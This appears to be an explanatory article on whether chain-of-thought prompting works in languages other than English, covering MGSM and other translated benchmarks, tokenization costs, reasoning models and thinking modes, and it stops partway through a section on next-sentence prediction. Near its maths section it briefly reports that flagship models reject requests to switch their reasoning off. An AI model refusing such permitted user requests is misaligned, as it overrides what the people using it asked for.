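# Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Languages Other Than English

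## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and what would transfer mean?

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique for getting a language model to write intermediate steps before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with English problems and English steps. Whether it works as well in German, Bengali or Twi depends partly on what "as well" means.

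### Language models, tokens and prompts

A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. To write an answer, it picks a continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It works in tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or part of a character.

A prompt is the text a user gives the model. It may contain only a question and an instruction, or it may also include a few solved examples of the task, called exemplars. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) call prompts with exemplars few-shot and prompts without them zero-shot in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. The model continues the pattern set by the exemplars without being retrained.

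### Steps before the answer

In ordinary few-shot prompting, each exemplar pairs a question with only its answer. The best-known example from Wei and colleagues asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. An ordinary exemplar states that the answer is 11. A chain-of-thought exemplar first explains that Roger starts with 5 balls, that two cans of three make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then gets a new question, about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, and tends to answer in the same form as the exemplar. For most of their maths tests, Wei and colleagues wrote eight chain-of-thought exemplars by hand.

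The steps matter because the model's output becomes part of its input, so once it has written "23 - 20 = 3", it can use the 3. Wei and colleagues also pointed out that a harder problem can take more steps and so receive more computation. They added that the steps might show a reader where a solution went wrong, but left open how fully a written chain accounts for the computation behind an answer.

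Kojima and colleagues removed the solved examples from the prompt. Their method runs the model twice. The first prompt is the question plus the words "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its steps. The second prompt joins the question, those steps and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model fills in the number. The method is convenient for languages in which nobody has written solved examples, although the experimenter still has to choose a language for the "step by step" instruction.

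A reasoning model writes long chains of thought without a chain-of-thought prompt. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) describes how such models are usually trained. Developers first train the model on questions paired with long worked solutions, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. The model's chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, often runs to tens of thousands of tokens. The model uses it to try approaches, abandon some and check its results.

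In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt determines whether the model writes out reasoning steps, and the exemplars in it determine their language. In a reasoning model, training has largely fixed both. An experimenter who wants a reasoning trace in Thai has to override that training, and may be unable to get an answer without a trace for comparison.

### One problem in four set-ups

*Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi et al., 2022) translates the tennis-ball problem into other languages and defines four ways of posing it. The German version begins "Roger hat 5 Tennisbälle. Er kauft noch 2 Dosen Tennisbälle" (Roger has five tennis balls. He buys two more cans of tennis balls). Each can holds three balls, and the question is how many he has now.

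In direct answering, the exemplar follows this German question with only "Antwort: 11". In native reasoning, the exemplar also includes reasoning steps in German. They begin "Roger begann mit 5 Bällen" (Roger began with five balls), work out that two cans of three make six, add 5 + 6 = 11, and end with "Die Antwort ist 11". In English reasoning, the question stays in German but the steps are in English. In translate-first, Google Translate translates the question into English before the model receives it, so the prompt contains no German.

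| Set-up | Question the model receives | Steps | Labels in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | German | none | DIRECT |
| Native reasoning | German | German | NATIVE-COT, Target-CoT |
| English reasoning | German | English | EN-COT, En-CoT |
| Translate-first | English translation | English | TRANSLATE-EN, translate-test |

Roger's problem is only an exemplar. The prompt contains up to six exemplars, followed by the question the model has to answer. That question might be about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at two dollars each. To work out her daily earnings, the model has to produce 16 - 3 - 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18 itself.

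Native reasoning requires a model to both understand German and reason in it. With English reasoning, the model only has to understand German, and it can write in the language that usually dominates its training text. Translate-first requires no German from the model, but any translation mistake changes the problem it is given.

Experiments that all use English reasoning can still differ in the language of their exemplar questions. Shi and colleagues tried exemplar questions in the test language, in English only, and in a mixture of six widely used languages.

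### Low-resource languages and the cost of a script

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, however many people speak it. Bengali has 300 million native speakers, according to *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), but it made up about 0.006% of the training data of PaLM, the Google model that Shi and colleagues tested. English made up 78%. Some languages have little text even in absolute terms. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof each have fewer than 50 million characters of available web text.

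Researchers draw the line between high- and low-resource languages in different places. Shi and colleagues counted a language as high-resource if it exceeded 0.1% of PaLM's training data, so Thai counted as underrepresented. Barua and colleagues sorted languages by their share of mC4, a large collection of web text, and placed Thai in a middle group with Afrikaans and Latvian. Swahili counts as low-resource in both studies, but it has far more web text than most African languages, so a good result in Swahili is weak evidence about Twi.

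Scarce text also affects how a model splits a language into tokens. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, explain the usual method, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. On the string "she shakes shoes", it first merges "s" and "h", then joins the preceding space to "sh", then merges "e" and "s". When most of the text is English, most merges go to English words and word parts, so a common English word ends up as one token, while a word in a rarer script may stay split into single characters or the bytes that encode them.

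The number of tokens a text needs depends heavily on the tokenizer, the component that splits it. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens for 2,009 professionally translated sentences in 25 pairings of an Indian language with a script. Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, but 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's, which has a larger vocabulary. Odia fell from 12.48 to 5.01 times, while Santali in its own Ol Chiki script rose from 12.76 to 13.72. With the newest tokenizer from Sarvam, a company that builds models for Indian languages, all 25 pairings needed at most 2.5 times as many tokens as English.

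The number of tokens a language needs doesn't depend only on its alphabet. Mizo uses Latin letters but needed roughly twice as many tokens as English on every tokenizer that Arimbur and colleagues measured, whereas Churchill and Skiena found that Danish, Swedish and Norwegian needed few. Comparisons per character can also mislead. In *M-GATE* (2026), Chinese, Japanese and Korean use about 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English, but a Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter, so the difference for the same content is a good deal smaller.

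In chain-of-thought prompting, every exemplar and every reasoning step uses up part of a limited space. GPT-3 accepted at most 2,048 tokens of input, so Shi and colleagues could fit six exemplars in English, German, French, Spanish and Swahili, five in Chinese and four in Japanese, but only one in Russian, Thai, Telugu or Bengali. Their GPT-3 scores for different languages therefore partly reflect the number of exemplars. Their PaLM experiments avoid this problem by using six in every language. Long reasoning in a language that needs more tokens also reaches the output limit sooner. This does not show that a model reasons worse in scripts that need more tokens, because Arimbur and colleagues measured cost, not the quality of answers.

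### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from tests that put the same questions in several languages.

GSM8K is the English source of the best-known translated test sets. It comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) and contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve.

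MGSM, by Shi and colleagues, consists of the first 250 GSM8K test problems, translated into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The translators were professionals who signed a promise not to use machine translation, but the published translations contain some errors.

AfriMGSM extends MGSM to more than a dozen other African languages, including Twi, Wolof and Yoruba. Adelani and colleagues also used professional translators. Most worked from English, but the Ewe, Lingala and Wolof translators worked from French.

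PolyMath covers 18 languages at four levels of difficulty, from school arithmetic to olympiad and research-level problems, with 125 problems at each level. Its easiest level comes from MGSM. For the other three levels, GPT-4o drafted translations and language experts corrected them. The experts found content errors in a fifth of the Swahili drafts at each of the two hardest levels.

*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers subjects beyond maths, including law. It has the same 11,829 multiple-choice questions, with up to ten options each, in 29 languages. A language model translated the questions, other models checked the output, and professional translators rated samples in 15 of the languages.

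The last group uses the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students whose answers are whole numbers. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, used GPT-4o to translate the 30 problems from 2024 into 55 languages. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, used GPT-4o-mini to translate the 2024 and 2025 problems into MGSM's ten languages.

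AIME problems are hard enough to distinguish between models that solve nearly all of MGSM, but there are few of them. One problem changes a score by 3.3 percentage points on a set of 30, compared with 0.4 points on MGSM's 250. The non-English versions also rely on machine translation, and the corrections to PolyMath suggest that machine translation is riskiest in languages such as Swahili.

### Three quantities

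These tests measure three differences in accuracy, all in percentage points. The gain from steps is accuracy with steps minus accuracy with direct answering, on the same questions in the same language. The language gap is accuracy on English questions minus accuracy on the same questions in another language. The native reasoning gap is accuracy with English reasoning minus accuracy with reasoning in the question's own language, on the same non-English questions.

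Suppose an imaginary model scores as follows, in per cent.

| | English questions | Same questions in language X |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 20 | 15 |
| Native reasoning | 60 | 35 |
| English reasoning | 60 | 45 |

Writing out reasoning steps adds 40 points in English. In language X, it adds 20 points when the reasoning is in X and 30 when the reasoning is in English, and this 10-point difference is the native reasoning gap. The gap between English and X is 5 points for direct answers, 25 with reasoning in X, and 15 with reasoning in English.

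The 25-point gap under native reasoning is the sum of the 15-point gap under English reasoning and the 10-point native reasoning gap. Barua and colleagues attribute a shortfall under English reasoning to trouble understanding the question, and the further drop under native reasoning to trouble reasoning in the language. This attribution is an interpretation, since reading a question in one language and reasoning in another might itself cause errors.

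The language gap also grew by 20 points, from 5 to 25, when the model began to write native steps. This increase equals the difference between the gain in English and the gain in X. Steps can therefore raise accuracy in every language while widening the gap between English and the others.

### Four meanings of transfer

The claim that chain-of-thought prompting transfers to X could mean four things. It may mean only that steps improve accuracy in X, which is true of the imaginary model. It may mean that steps help as much in X as in English, which is false of the model because it gains 20 points in X and 40 in English. A more demanding reading is that accuracy in X equals accuracy in English once the model uses steps. The claim may also mean that the model can write its steps in X without losing accuracy, in which case the native reasoning gap is zero or negative.

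A model can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Reasoning steps could improve its accuracy equally in both languages and leave the gap between them unchanged. It could write its steps in X without losing accuracy and still do much worse than in English, because it misunderstands many questions whichever language it reasons in. It could also match its English accuracy when it reasons in English, but do far worse when it has to write its reasoning in X.

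Gains should be compared carefully when English accuracy is high. A model that solves 90% of English problems without steps can gain at most 10 points in English, so a larger gain in X may show only that X had more room to improve.

Which meaning of transfer matters depends on the use. Someone who wants only a correct number can accept steps in English. Qi and colleagues stress that users can check a trace only if they can read it. For a pupil who has to follow the working in Swahili, the native reasoning gap measures the accuracy lost by reasoning in that language.

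## Do step-by-step prompts help on maths problems in other languages?

Asking a model to write out its steps can greatly raise its accuracy on maths problems in languages that make up almost none of its training text, but only if the model understands the question. A 2022 experiment with two models found both the gain and this limit. Later tests have mostly confirmed these findings, although the gain is now harder to measure because newer models often write steps without being asked.

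### The 2022 experiment

*Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* compares two models on the 250 MGSM problems, in English and ten other languages. The models are text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and PaLM-540B, which has 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Both are long obsolete, but later studies still copy the study's design.

Shi and colleagues tested each model in all four set-ups, using up to six exemplars with questions in the test language. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each score comes from a single answer per question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

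| Model and set-up | Average of 11 languages | English | German | Thai | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, direct answering | 18.6 | 22.0 | 18.8 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| PaLM, native reasoning | 48.1 | 62.4 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 45.6 | 35.2 |
| PaLM, English reasoning | 51.3 | 62.4 | 53.6 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 44.4 |
| PaLM, translate-first | 55.0 | 62.4 | 57.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| GPT-3, direct answering | 11.7 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
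| GPT-3, native reasoning | 26.4 | 53.6 | 36.0 | 10.8 | 0.4 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3, English reasoning | 31.6 | 53.6 | 44.0 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 20.8 |
| GPT-3, translate-first | 45.6 | 53.6 | 46.4 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 37.6 |

The averages include English, where the three step-by-step set-ups are identical. Across the other ten languages, PaLM averaged 18.3% with direct answering, 46.7% with native reasoning, 50.1% with English reasoning and 54.2% with translate-first.

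Step-by-step prompts improved PaLM's maths results in every language tested. When PaLM wrote the steps in the language of the problem, the gains outside English ranged from 19.6 points in Swahili to 36.8 in Spanish. The gain on English problems was 40.4 points, and no other language matched it, even when PaLM wrote the steps in English. Step-by-step prompts also helped PaLM on XCOPA, a common-sense test, but not on XL-WiC, a test of word meanings.

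### The three quantities for PaLM in Swahili

PaLM solved 15.6% of the Swahili problems when it answered directly, 35.2% when it reasoned step by step in Swahili and 44.4% when it did so in English. Swahili steps raised accuracy by 19.6 points and English steps by 28.8, a difference of 9.2 points.

On the English versions of the same problems, PaLM scored 22.0% without step-by-step reasoning and 62.4% with it. Swahili trailed English by 6.4 points with direct answering, 27.2 points with reasoning in Swahili and 18.0 points with reasoning in English. Reasoning in Swahili more than doubled accuracy in that language but also quadrupled the gap with English. Some of that widening results from low starting scores, because there is little room for a gap when a model can solve only a fifth of the problems in any language.

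A shortage of training text does not fully explain the native reasoning gap, which is how much higher a model scores with English steps than with steps in the question's language. PaLM's gap was 9.6 points in Japanese, slightly larger than in Swahili, although PaLM was trained on about 75 times as much Japanese text. In Thai, PaLM scored higher with Thai steps (52.8%) than with English ones (49.6%).

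### GPT-3 in Telugu

GPT-3 solved two of the 250 Telugu problems when it answered directly and one when it reasoned in Telugu. It solved 14 when it reasoned in English, and 107 (42.8%) when the problems were first translated into English.

GPT-3 could evidently do much of the arithmetic. Its steps were in English in the last two set-ups, so the 37-point difference between them must come from the language of the questions. The pattern was similar but less extreme in Bengali, Thai and Swahili. Across these four languages, native steps raised GPT-3's average only from 5.7% to 7.2%, while translate-first reached 40.7%. Across German, French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, native steps raised its average from 15.1% to 34.7%.

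GPT-3 had room for only one Telugu exemplar, which probably lowered its score but cannot explain the failure. It also received one exemplar in Russian, where native-language steps added 16 points, and all six in Swahili, where the steps added 2.4 points. PaLM still solved 38% of the problems with a single Telugu exemplar.

### Model size

Shi and colleagues also tested native reasoning on smaller versions of PaLM, giving each model six exemplars. Average accuracy was 4.0% with 8 billion parameters, 20.0% with 62 billion and 48.1% with 540 billion. The smallest model did worse with reasoning steps than the largest did without them.

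Swahili accuracy rose from 2.4% to 9.6% to 35.2% across the three model sizes. All three were trained on the same amount of text in each language, so the larger models made better use of the same text. English accuracy rose by more points, and its lead over Swahili grew from 4.0 to 20.8 to 27.2 points. As a share of English accuracy, however, Swahili accuracy rose from about a third at 62 billion parameters to over half at 540 billion.

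Adding exemplars also helped, but much less than adding parameters. PaLM-540B averaged 38.9% with one exemplar, 43.7% with two, 45.1% with four and 48.1% with six.

### The language of the exemplars

Someone working in a low-resource language may have no solved examples in it. Shi and colleagues tested two substitutes with PaLM, both with the reasoning steps written in English. One prompt used only English examples. The other had one example question in each of English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

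| Language of the exemplar questions | Average of 11 languages | German | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test question | 51.3 | 53.6 | 49.6 | 44.4 |
| Mixture of six languages | 48.7 | 53.2 | 46.8 | 43.6 |
| English only | 34.7 | 46.0 | 17.2 | 24.8 |

With English-only exemplars, step-by-step prompting gave PaLM almost no gain in Thai, where it scored 16.8% without steps. The mixed-language exemplars restored most of the gain, although none were in Thai. PaLM apparently needed exemplars showing that questions could be in languages other than English, but these did not have to include the test language.

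*Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) also found, with newer models, that worked examples in a mixture of high-resource languages consistently beat English-only ones, most clearly when the test question was in a low-resource language. Even irrelevant non-English sentences in the prompt produced a measurable gain, so part of the benefit does not come from the worked solutions.

Exemplars can also be machine-translated. Lai and Nissim (2024), in *mCoT*, translated English exemplars with Google Translate and compared them with the human translations from Shi and colleagues. The two sets gave very similar accuracy for every model and language they tried. The comparison did not cover machine-translated test questions.

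### Does the amount of training text matter?

PaLM's scores depended surprisingly little on how much of its training text was in each language. When it reasoned in the language of the problem, it averaged 47.9% over six high-resource languages and 44.9% over Thai, Telugu, Bengali and Swahili. It did about as well in Bengali (46.0%) as in French (46.4%), although French made up 550 times as much of its training text. Shi and colleagues concluded that large models can transfer reasoning ability to languages that are rare in their training text.

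That conclusion holds for PaLM but not for models in general. GPT-3 averaged 34.7% and 7.2% on the same two groups of languages. Lai and Nissim gave similar prompts to open-weight models from the Llama 2, Qwen and Mistral families. Qwen-7B scored above 30% in most high-resource languages and below 10% in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. The largest Qwen and Mistral models matched or beat PaLM in high-resource languages but scored lower than it in the other languages.

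In a much larger comparison, *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) also found that a language's resources had a strong effect. They turned 100 school maths problems into templates, had native speakers check them in 15 languages, and generated 20 versions of each by changing names and numbers. All 46 model configurations they tested were given a prompt that asked for steps. They measured a language's resources by its number of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text, and fitted a statistical model to the results. Models had roughly double the odds of a correct answer in a language with about seven times as many pages. They estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

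### How far to trust differences on 250 questions

A score near 50% on 250 questions has a 95% margin of error of about six points. PaLM's gains from steps are far larger than that in every language, but many of the smaller differences fall within it. PaLM answered eight more questions correctly with Thai steps than with English steps, and three more with English steps than with Telugu steps. The 3-point difference between its averages for high-resource and low-resource languages is also too small to support a ranking.

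Because both set-ups are tested on the same questions, a paired test can be more sensitive than comparing two separate margins. McNemar's test, for example, uses only the questions that one set-up gets right and the other gets wrong. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which varies the numbers and names in MGSM problems, applied this test to DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy was significantly lower with native steps than with English steps in Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo and Amharic, but not in Chinese. The difference was also not significant in Twi, where both models had their lowest scores.

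### Steps written as programs

Reasoning steps can also be written as code. *When natural language is not enough* (Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch, 2025) compared worded steps with program-style steps, an approach known as program-aided language models (PAL). In a program-style exemplar, the problem about Roger's tennis balls is worked out in Python. One line sets `tennis_balls` to 5, another sets `bought_balls` to 2 * 3, and a third adds them. Comments in the question's language explain each line.

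Ranaldi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem about a lemon tree. The tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to look after, and yields seven lemons a year that sell for $1.50 each. The worded solution added the planting cost to the yearly cost, calculated a loss every year, and gave an answer of 1.09 years. The program-style solution kept the planting cost separate from the yearly profit and gave 12 years. This is closer but one year too low, because the owner only breaks even after 12 years and starts to make money in the thirteenth.

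The table shows average accuracy on MGSM in per cent. Ranaldi and colleagues averaged the scores of some related models, such as Llama 2 and its programming variant Code Llama.

| Models | Direct answering | Worded steps | Program-style steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.1 | 68.4 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5 group | 48.5 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2 group, 70 billion parameters | 45.9 | 51.0 | 51.5 |
| Llama 2 group, 7 billion parameters | 42.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
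| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 49.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 |

On average, program-style steps beat worded steps in eight of ten languages. Ranaldi and colleagues recommend them especially for low-resource languages, where they led by just over 2.1 points, compared with about 1.8 in high-resource ones. That 0.3-point difference is weak support for the advice. The modest lead in both groups is better supported.

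When the exemplars' reasoning steps were written in a low-resource language, the models often answered mostly in English instead, and these answers tended to be more accurate. A score labelled native reasoning may therefore include a good deal of English reasoning, which makes the loss of accuracy from reasoning in such a language look smaller than it is.

### When a direct answer contains steps

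Step-by-step prompts added 29.5 points to PaLM's average in 2022, but prompts for steps written in words added only 1.3 points to GPT-4's in the comparison by Ranaldi and colleagues. GPT-4 is a better model and solved two thirds of the problems without being prompted for steps. It is harder to explain why Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters could solve 42.5% of MGSM problems with direct answers, when PaLM, with nearly 80 times as many parameters, solved 18.6%. Better training may be part of the reason. Some of the supposedly direct answers may also have contained steps.

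Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, showed that this is common in English. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning in the direct condition. They then asked 29 downloadable models for only the final answer. On GSM8K, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and most of these contained a step towards the solution.

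To force a direct answer, Ariel and colleagues wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after 16 more tokens. For the most accurate model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting was much larger when measured against these forced answers than against the direct answers the model gave on request. On competition maths problems, the gains were 16.0 and 2.7 points. On GSM8K, they were 6.1 and 1.4 points.

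Ariel and colleagues found that five exemplars with bare answers cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. Shi and colleagues used the same kind of exemplars for direct answering in their 2022 experiment, so their baseline probably contained few hidden reasoning steps. This makes their experiment look sounder than many later ones.

Comparisons between languages could be misleading if models reason without being asked to more often in some languages than in others. Ariel and colleagues found that models wrote longer replies to questions that were harder for them. If a problem is harder for a model in Bengali than in English, the model might write more unrequested steps in Bengali, and the measured gain from step-by-step prompts would be too small in that language. This is a conjecture, since their experiments were all in English.

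There is reason for caution about small gains such as those in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Bengali Math Word Problem Solving* (2025). On SOMADHAN, a set of Bengali word problems, step-by-step exemplars raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 68% to 71% and that of a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces from 44% to 51%. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy, and the best score, 47%, came from an ordinary prompt without exemplars. QwQ, another reasoning model, responded only in English even when the exemplars were in Bengali.

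### Forcing an answer in eleven languages

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on MGSM with their reasoning cut short. They used three models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all built by training Qwen2.5 on traces from DeepSeek-R1. They made each model reason in the language of the question, then cut its trace off after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and had it give a numerical answer each time.

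With no reasoning trace, accuracy was around 20% in English, French and Chinese, about what PaLM reached in 2022. This suggests that models still rarely do well on these problems when they have no room for steps. Some of the correct answers may also have been memorised. Liu and colleagues took the questions that a model could solve without a trace and changed one number in each. In roughly three cases out of ten, at least one of the model's ten attempts still gave the old answer. About a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, so the true share of memorised answers is somewhat lower.

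The largest model's average score across all the cut-off points was 75% in English, 70% in Chinese and 69% in Thai, but 38% in Swahili and 39% in Telugu. Liu and colleagues interpret this as weaker unwritten reasoning in low-resource languages, with more dependence on the written steps. The average alone cannot establish that, because a model that misreads a Swahili question will score badly at every cut-off, including the one where it has all its written steps.

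On the much harder AIME problems, the same model averaged 18% in English and 1% in Swahili. In every language, models rarely reached an answer to these problems before writing it out. When accuracy without steps is close to zero, the gain from steps nearly equals accuracy with steps, so a language with a low score on hard problems must also have a low gain.

### Thinking switched off and on

Some recent models have a thinking mode, which lets the user switch the reasoning trace on or off. Enevoldsen and colleagues provide the best comparison by language, having run 11 models both ways. Their prompt asked for step-by-step solutions in both cases, so the runs with thinking off correspond to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The difference between the two settings shows what a long trace adds to short steps.

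The table gives accuracy in per cent, with thinking off and then on. Each model's lowest-scoring language was the same in both modes.

| Model | English | Mean of 14 other languages | Language gap in points | Lowest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.9 → 98.0 | 93.5 → 94.7 | 4.4 → 3.3 | Marathi, 86.9 → 90.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.5 → 96.2 | 88.9 → 91.4 | 7.6 → 4.8 | Icelandic, 80.8 → 88.4 |
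| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.7 → 97.5 | 76.9 → 89.3 | 16.8 → 8.2 | Marathi, 35.7 → 66.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.1 → 90.3 | 55.6 → 74.4 | 27.5 → 16.0 | Icelandic, 23.4 → 41.8 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 82.6 → 82.0 | 41.5 → 53.4 | 41.1 → 28.6 | Estonian, 7.3 → 18.2 |

The gap shrank in all 11 models when thinking was on, whereas steps widened it for PaLM. But the two comparisons have different starting points. PaLM went from no steps to short steps on problems it mostly could not solve in any language, while these models go from short steps to long traces on problems that several of them nearly always solve in English.

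That could mean the gap shrinks only because English scores have reached their ceiling. This must be part of the explanation for the strongest models, but it does not fit Granite 3.2 8B, an IBM model that stayed at about 82% in English while its average in the other languages rose by 12 points. Enevoldsen and colleagues tried to test the explanation by excluding every model that scored above 90% in English, but this left only three models with both modes, too few to draw a conclusion.

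In their statistical model, thinking roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer on average. The benefit was larger for small models and for languages with less web text. Thinking multiplied the odds by about 2.4 in a language one standard deviation below the average in web pages, compared with 1.6 in a language one standard deviation above it. The difference became less certain when they allowed each problem to have its own difficulty in each language.

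Part of the improvement may come from models following the answer format more often. Enevoldsen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to put it in the requested box, and models used the box in 94.5% of German responses but only 77.1% of Marathi ones. If a long trace makes a model more likely to follow the format, it will raise the score even if the reasoning is no better.

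Much of the benefit of thinking in the Qwen3 results probably comes from long reasoning in English, so the gains don't show that models reason well in Marathi or Icelandic. *x1* (2026), which trains Qwen3 models to choose the language they think in, describes English as the original models' dominant reasoning language, though it reports that they reason in Russian and Chinese on problems in those languages.

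On school-level problems, the gain from thinking is now small for strong models in well-resourced languages but can still be very large for small models in poorly resourced ones. The 15 languages include no African language other than Arabic, so the comparison does not test whether thinking helps as much in Swahili, Yoruba or Twi as in Marathi. Enevoldsen and colleagues report that, for the same amount of computation, switching to a larger model often narrows the gap more than turning thinking on, although thinking produced the largest reductions.

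This kind of comparison is no longer possible with the most capable models. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and reject requests to switch reasoning off. To measure how much step-by-step reasoning helps those models in any language, an experimenter has to ask for only the answer, which the model may not give, or write the beginning of the answer for it.

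## Do step-by-step prompts help on tasks other than maths?

Outside maths, step-by-step prompts usually improve accuracy only slightly, and on some tasks they lower it. In English, they help mainly when a model has to compute the answer. Experimental results in other languages are much the same, except that step-by-step prompts sometimes help with common-sense and knowledge questions in languages a model handles less well, even when they don't in English.

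### The pattern in English

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of step-by-step prompting with direct answering from 110 papers. Step-by-step prompting added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words; 12.3 on maths; and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with step-by-step prompting and 56.1% without.

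They also ran 14 models on 20 English datasets, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from school level to professional exams. Up to 95% of the gain from step-by-step prompts on MMLU came from items where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues split problems into planning and execution. A model first turned a question into a plan, such as a short Python program, and then either answered at once or worked through the plan in steps. Most of the gain came from working through the plan, and little from having one. A Python interpreter running the same plan usually did even better. Steps seem to help by keeping track of intermediate results, and a question such as "Where on a river can you hold a cup upright to catch water?" has few of these.

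If that explanation is right, steps should add little in any language when the answer depends on recalling a fact or recognising a meaning.

### Causal common sense

Each XCOPA question gives a short statement and asks which of two options was its cause or its result. There are 500 test questions in each of 11 languages, not including English, and guessing scores 50%. In *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, Shi and colleagues tested PaLM and Codex, an OpenAI model, with four exemplars drawn from Turkish, Chinese, Tamil and Quechua. In the step-by-step version, each exemplar included a short explanation in English. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy in seven of the languages, in per cent.

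| Language | PaLM, direct | PaLM, English steps | Codex, direct | Codex, English steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 83.7 | 89.9 | 73.3 | 80.7 |
| Italian | 96.0 | 97.4 | 95.4 | 96.6 |
| Thai | 87.2 | 90.2 | 70.2 | 84.2 |
| Estonian | 77.4 | 91.0 | 73.8 | 88.8 |
| Haitian Creole | 78.0 | 89.6 | 55.6 | 79.6 |
| Swahili | 69.4 | 85.4 | 56.0 | 67.4 |
| Tamil | 85.4 | 90.8 | 54.6 | 55.8 |
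| Quechua | 61.0 | 66.8 | 51.2 | 52.2 |

These gains are hard to reconcile with the English pattern, since XCOPA requires no calculation. They are also uneven, with Estonian, Haitian Creole and Swahili accounting for three fifths of PaLM's total gain. In Italian, Indonesian and Turkish, where PaLM already scored above 92%, step-by-step prompts added less than two points, which is within sampling error for 500 questions.

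Step-by-step prompting barely changed Codex's accuracy in Quechua and Tamil, although the prompt included examples from both languages. Low accuracy without the steps does not by itself explain this. Codex scored about 55% in Haitian Creole, Swahili and Tamil when it answered directly, but step-by-step prompting added 24.0, 11.4 and 1.2 points respectively. Codex probably understood enough Haitian Creole to reason about the questions in English, but not enough Tamil.

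### Word meanings

In XL-WiC, a model reads two sentences containing the same word and decides whether the word has the same sense in both. PaLM's average over 12 languages fell from 66.7% to 63.2% when it wrote reasoning steps in English. Its score dropped in ten of the languages, most sharply in Croatian (65.0% to 55.9%) and Japanese (64.0% to 55.6%). Codex's average hardly changed, from 60.8% to 61.4%, as its score rose in seven languages and fell in five.

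Shi and colleagues suggest that their prompts may not have been the best, and doubt that the task needs reasoning that can be spelled out in steps. The task is hard in English too, where PaLM scored only 64.6%.

### Choosing the next sentence

*Testing Cross-Lingual Text Comprehension in LLMs Using Next Sentence Prediction* (Chavan and Mostow, 2025) uses children's stories from the African Storybook website. The model has to choose which of two sentences comes next in a story. In one story, Chicken and Millipede go to play football and Chicken is the goalkeeper. The correct choice is "Millipede scored three goals", and the other is "Chicken swallowed Millipede", which comes later. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 1,000 questions per language, first with direct answering and then with step-by-step prompts.

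| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.5 → 83.0 | 77.6 → 74.5 | 76.2 → 75.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.7 → 80.2 | 77.2 → 71.1 | 74.4 → 71.3 |
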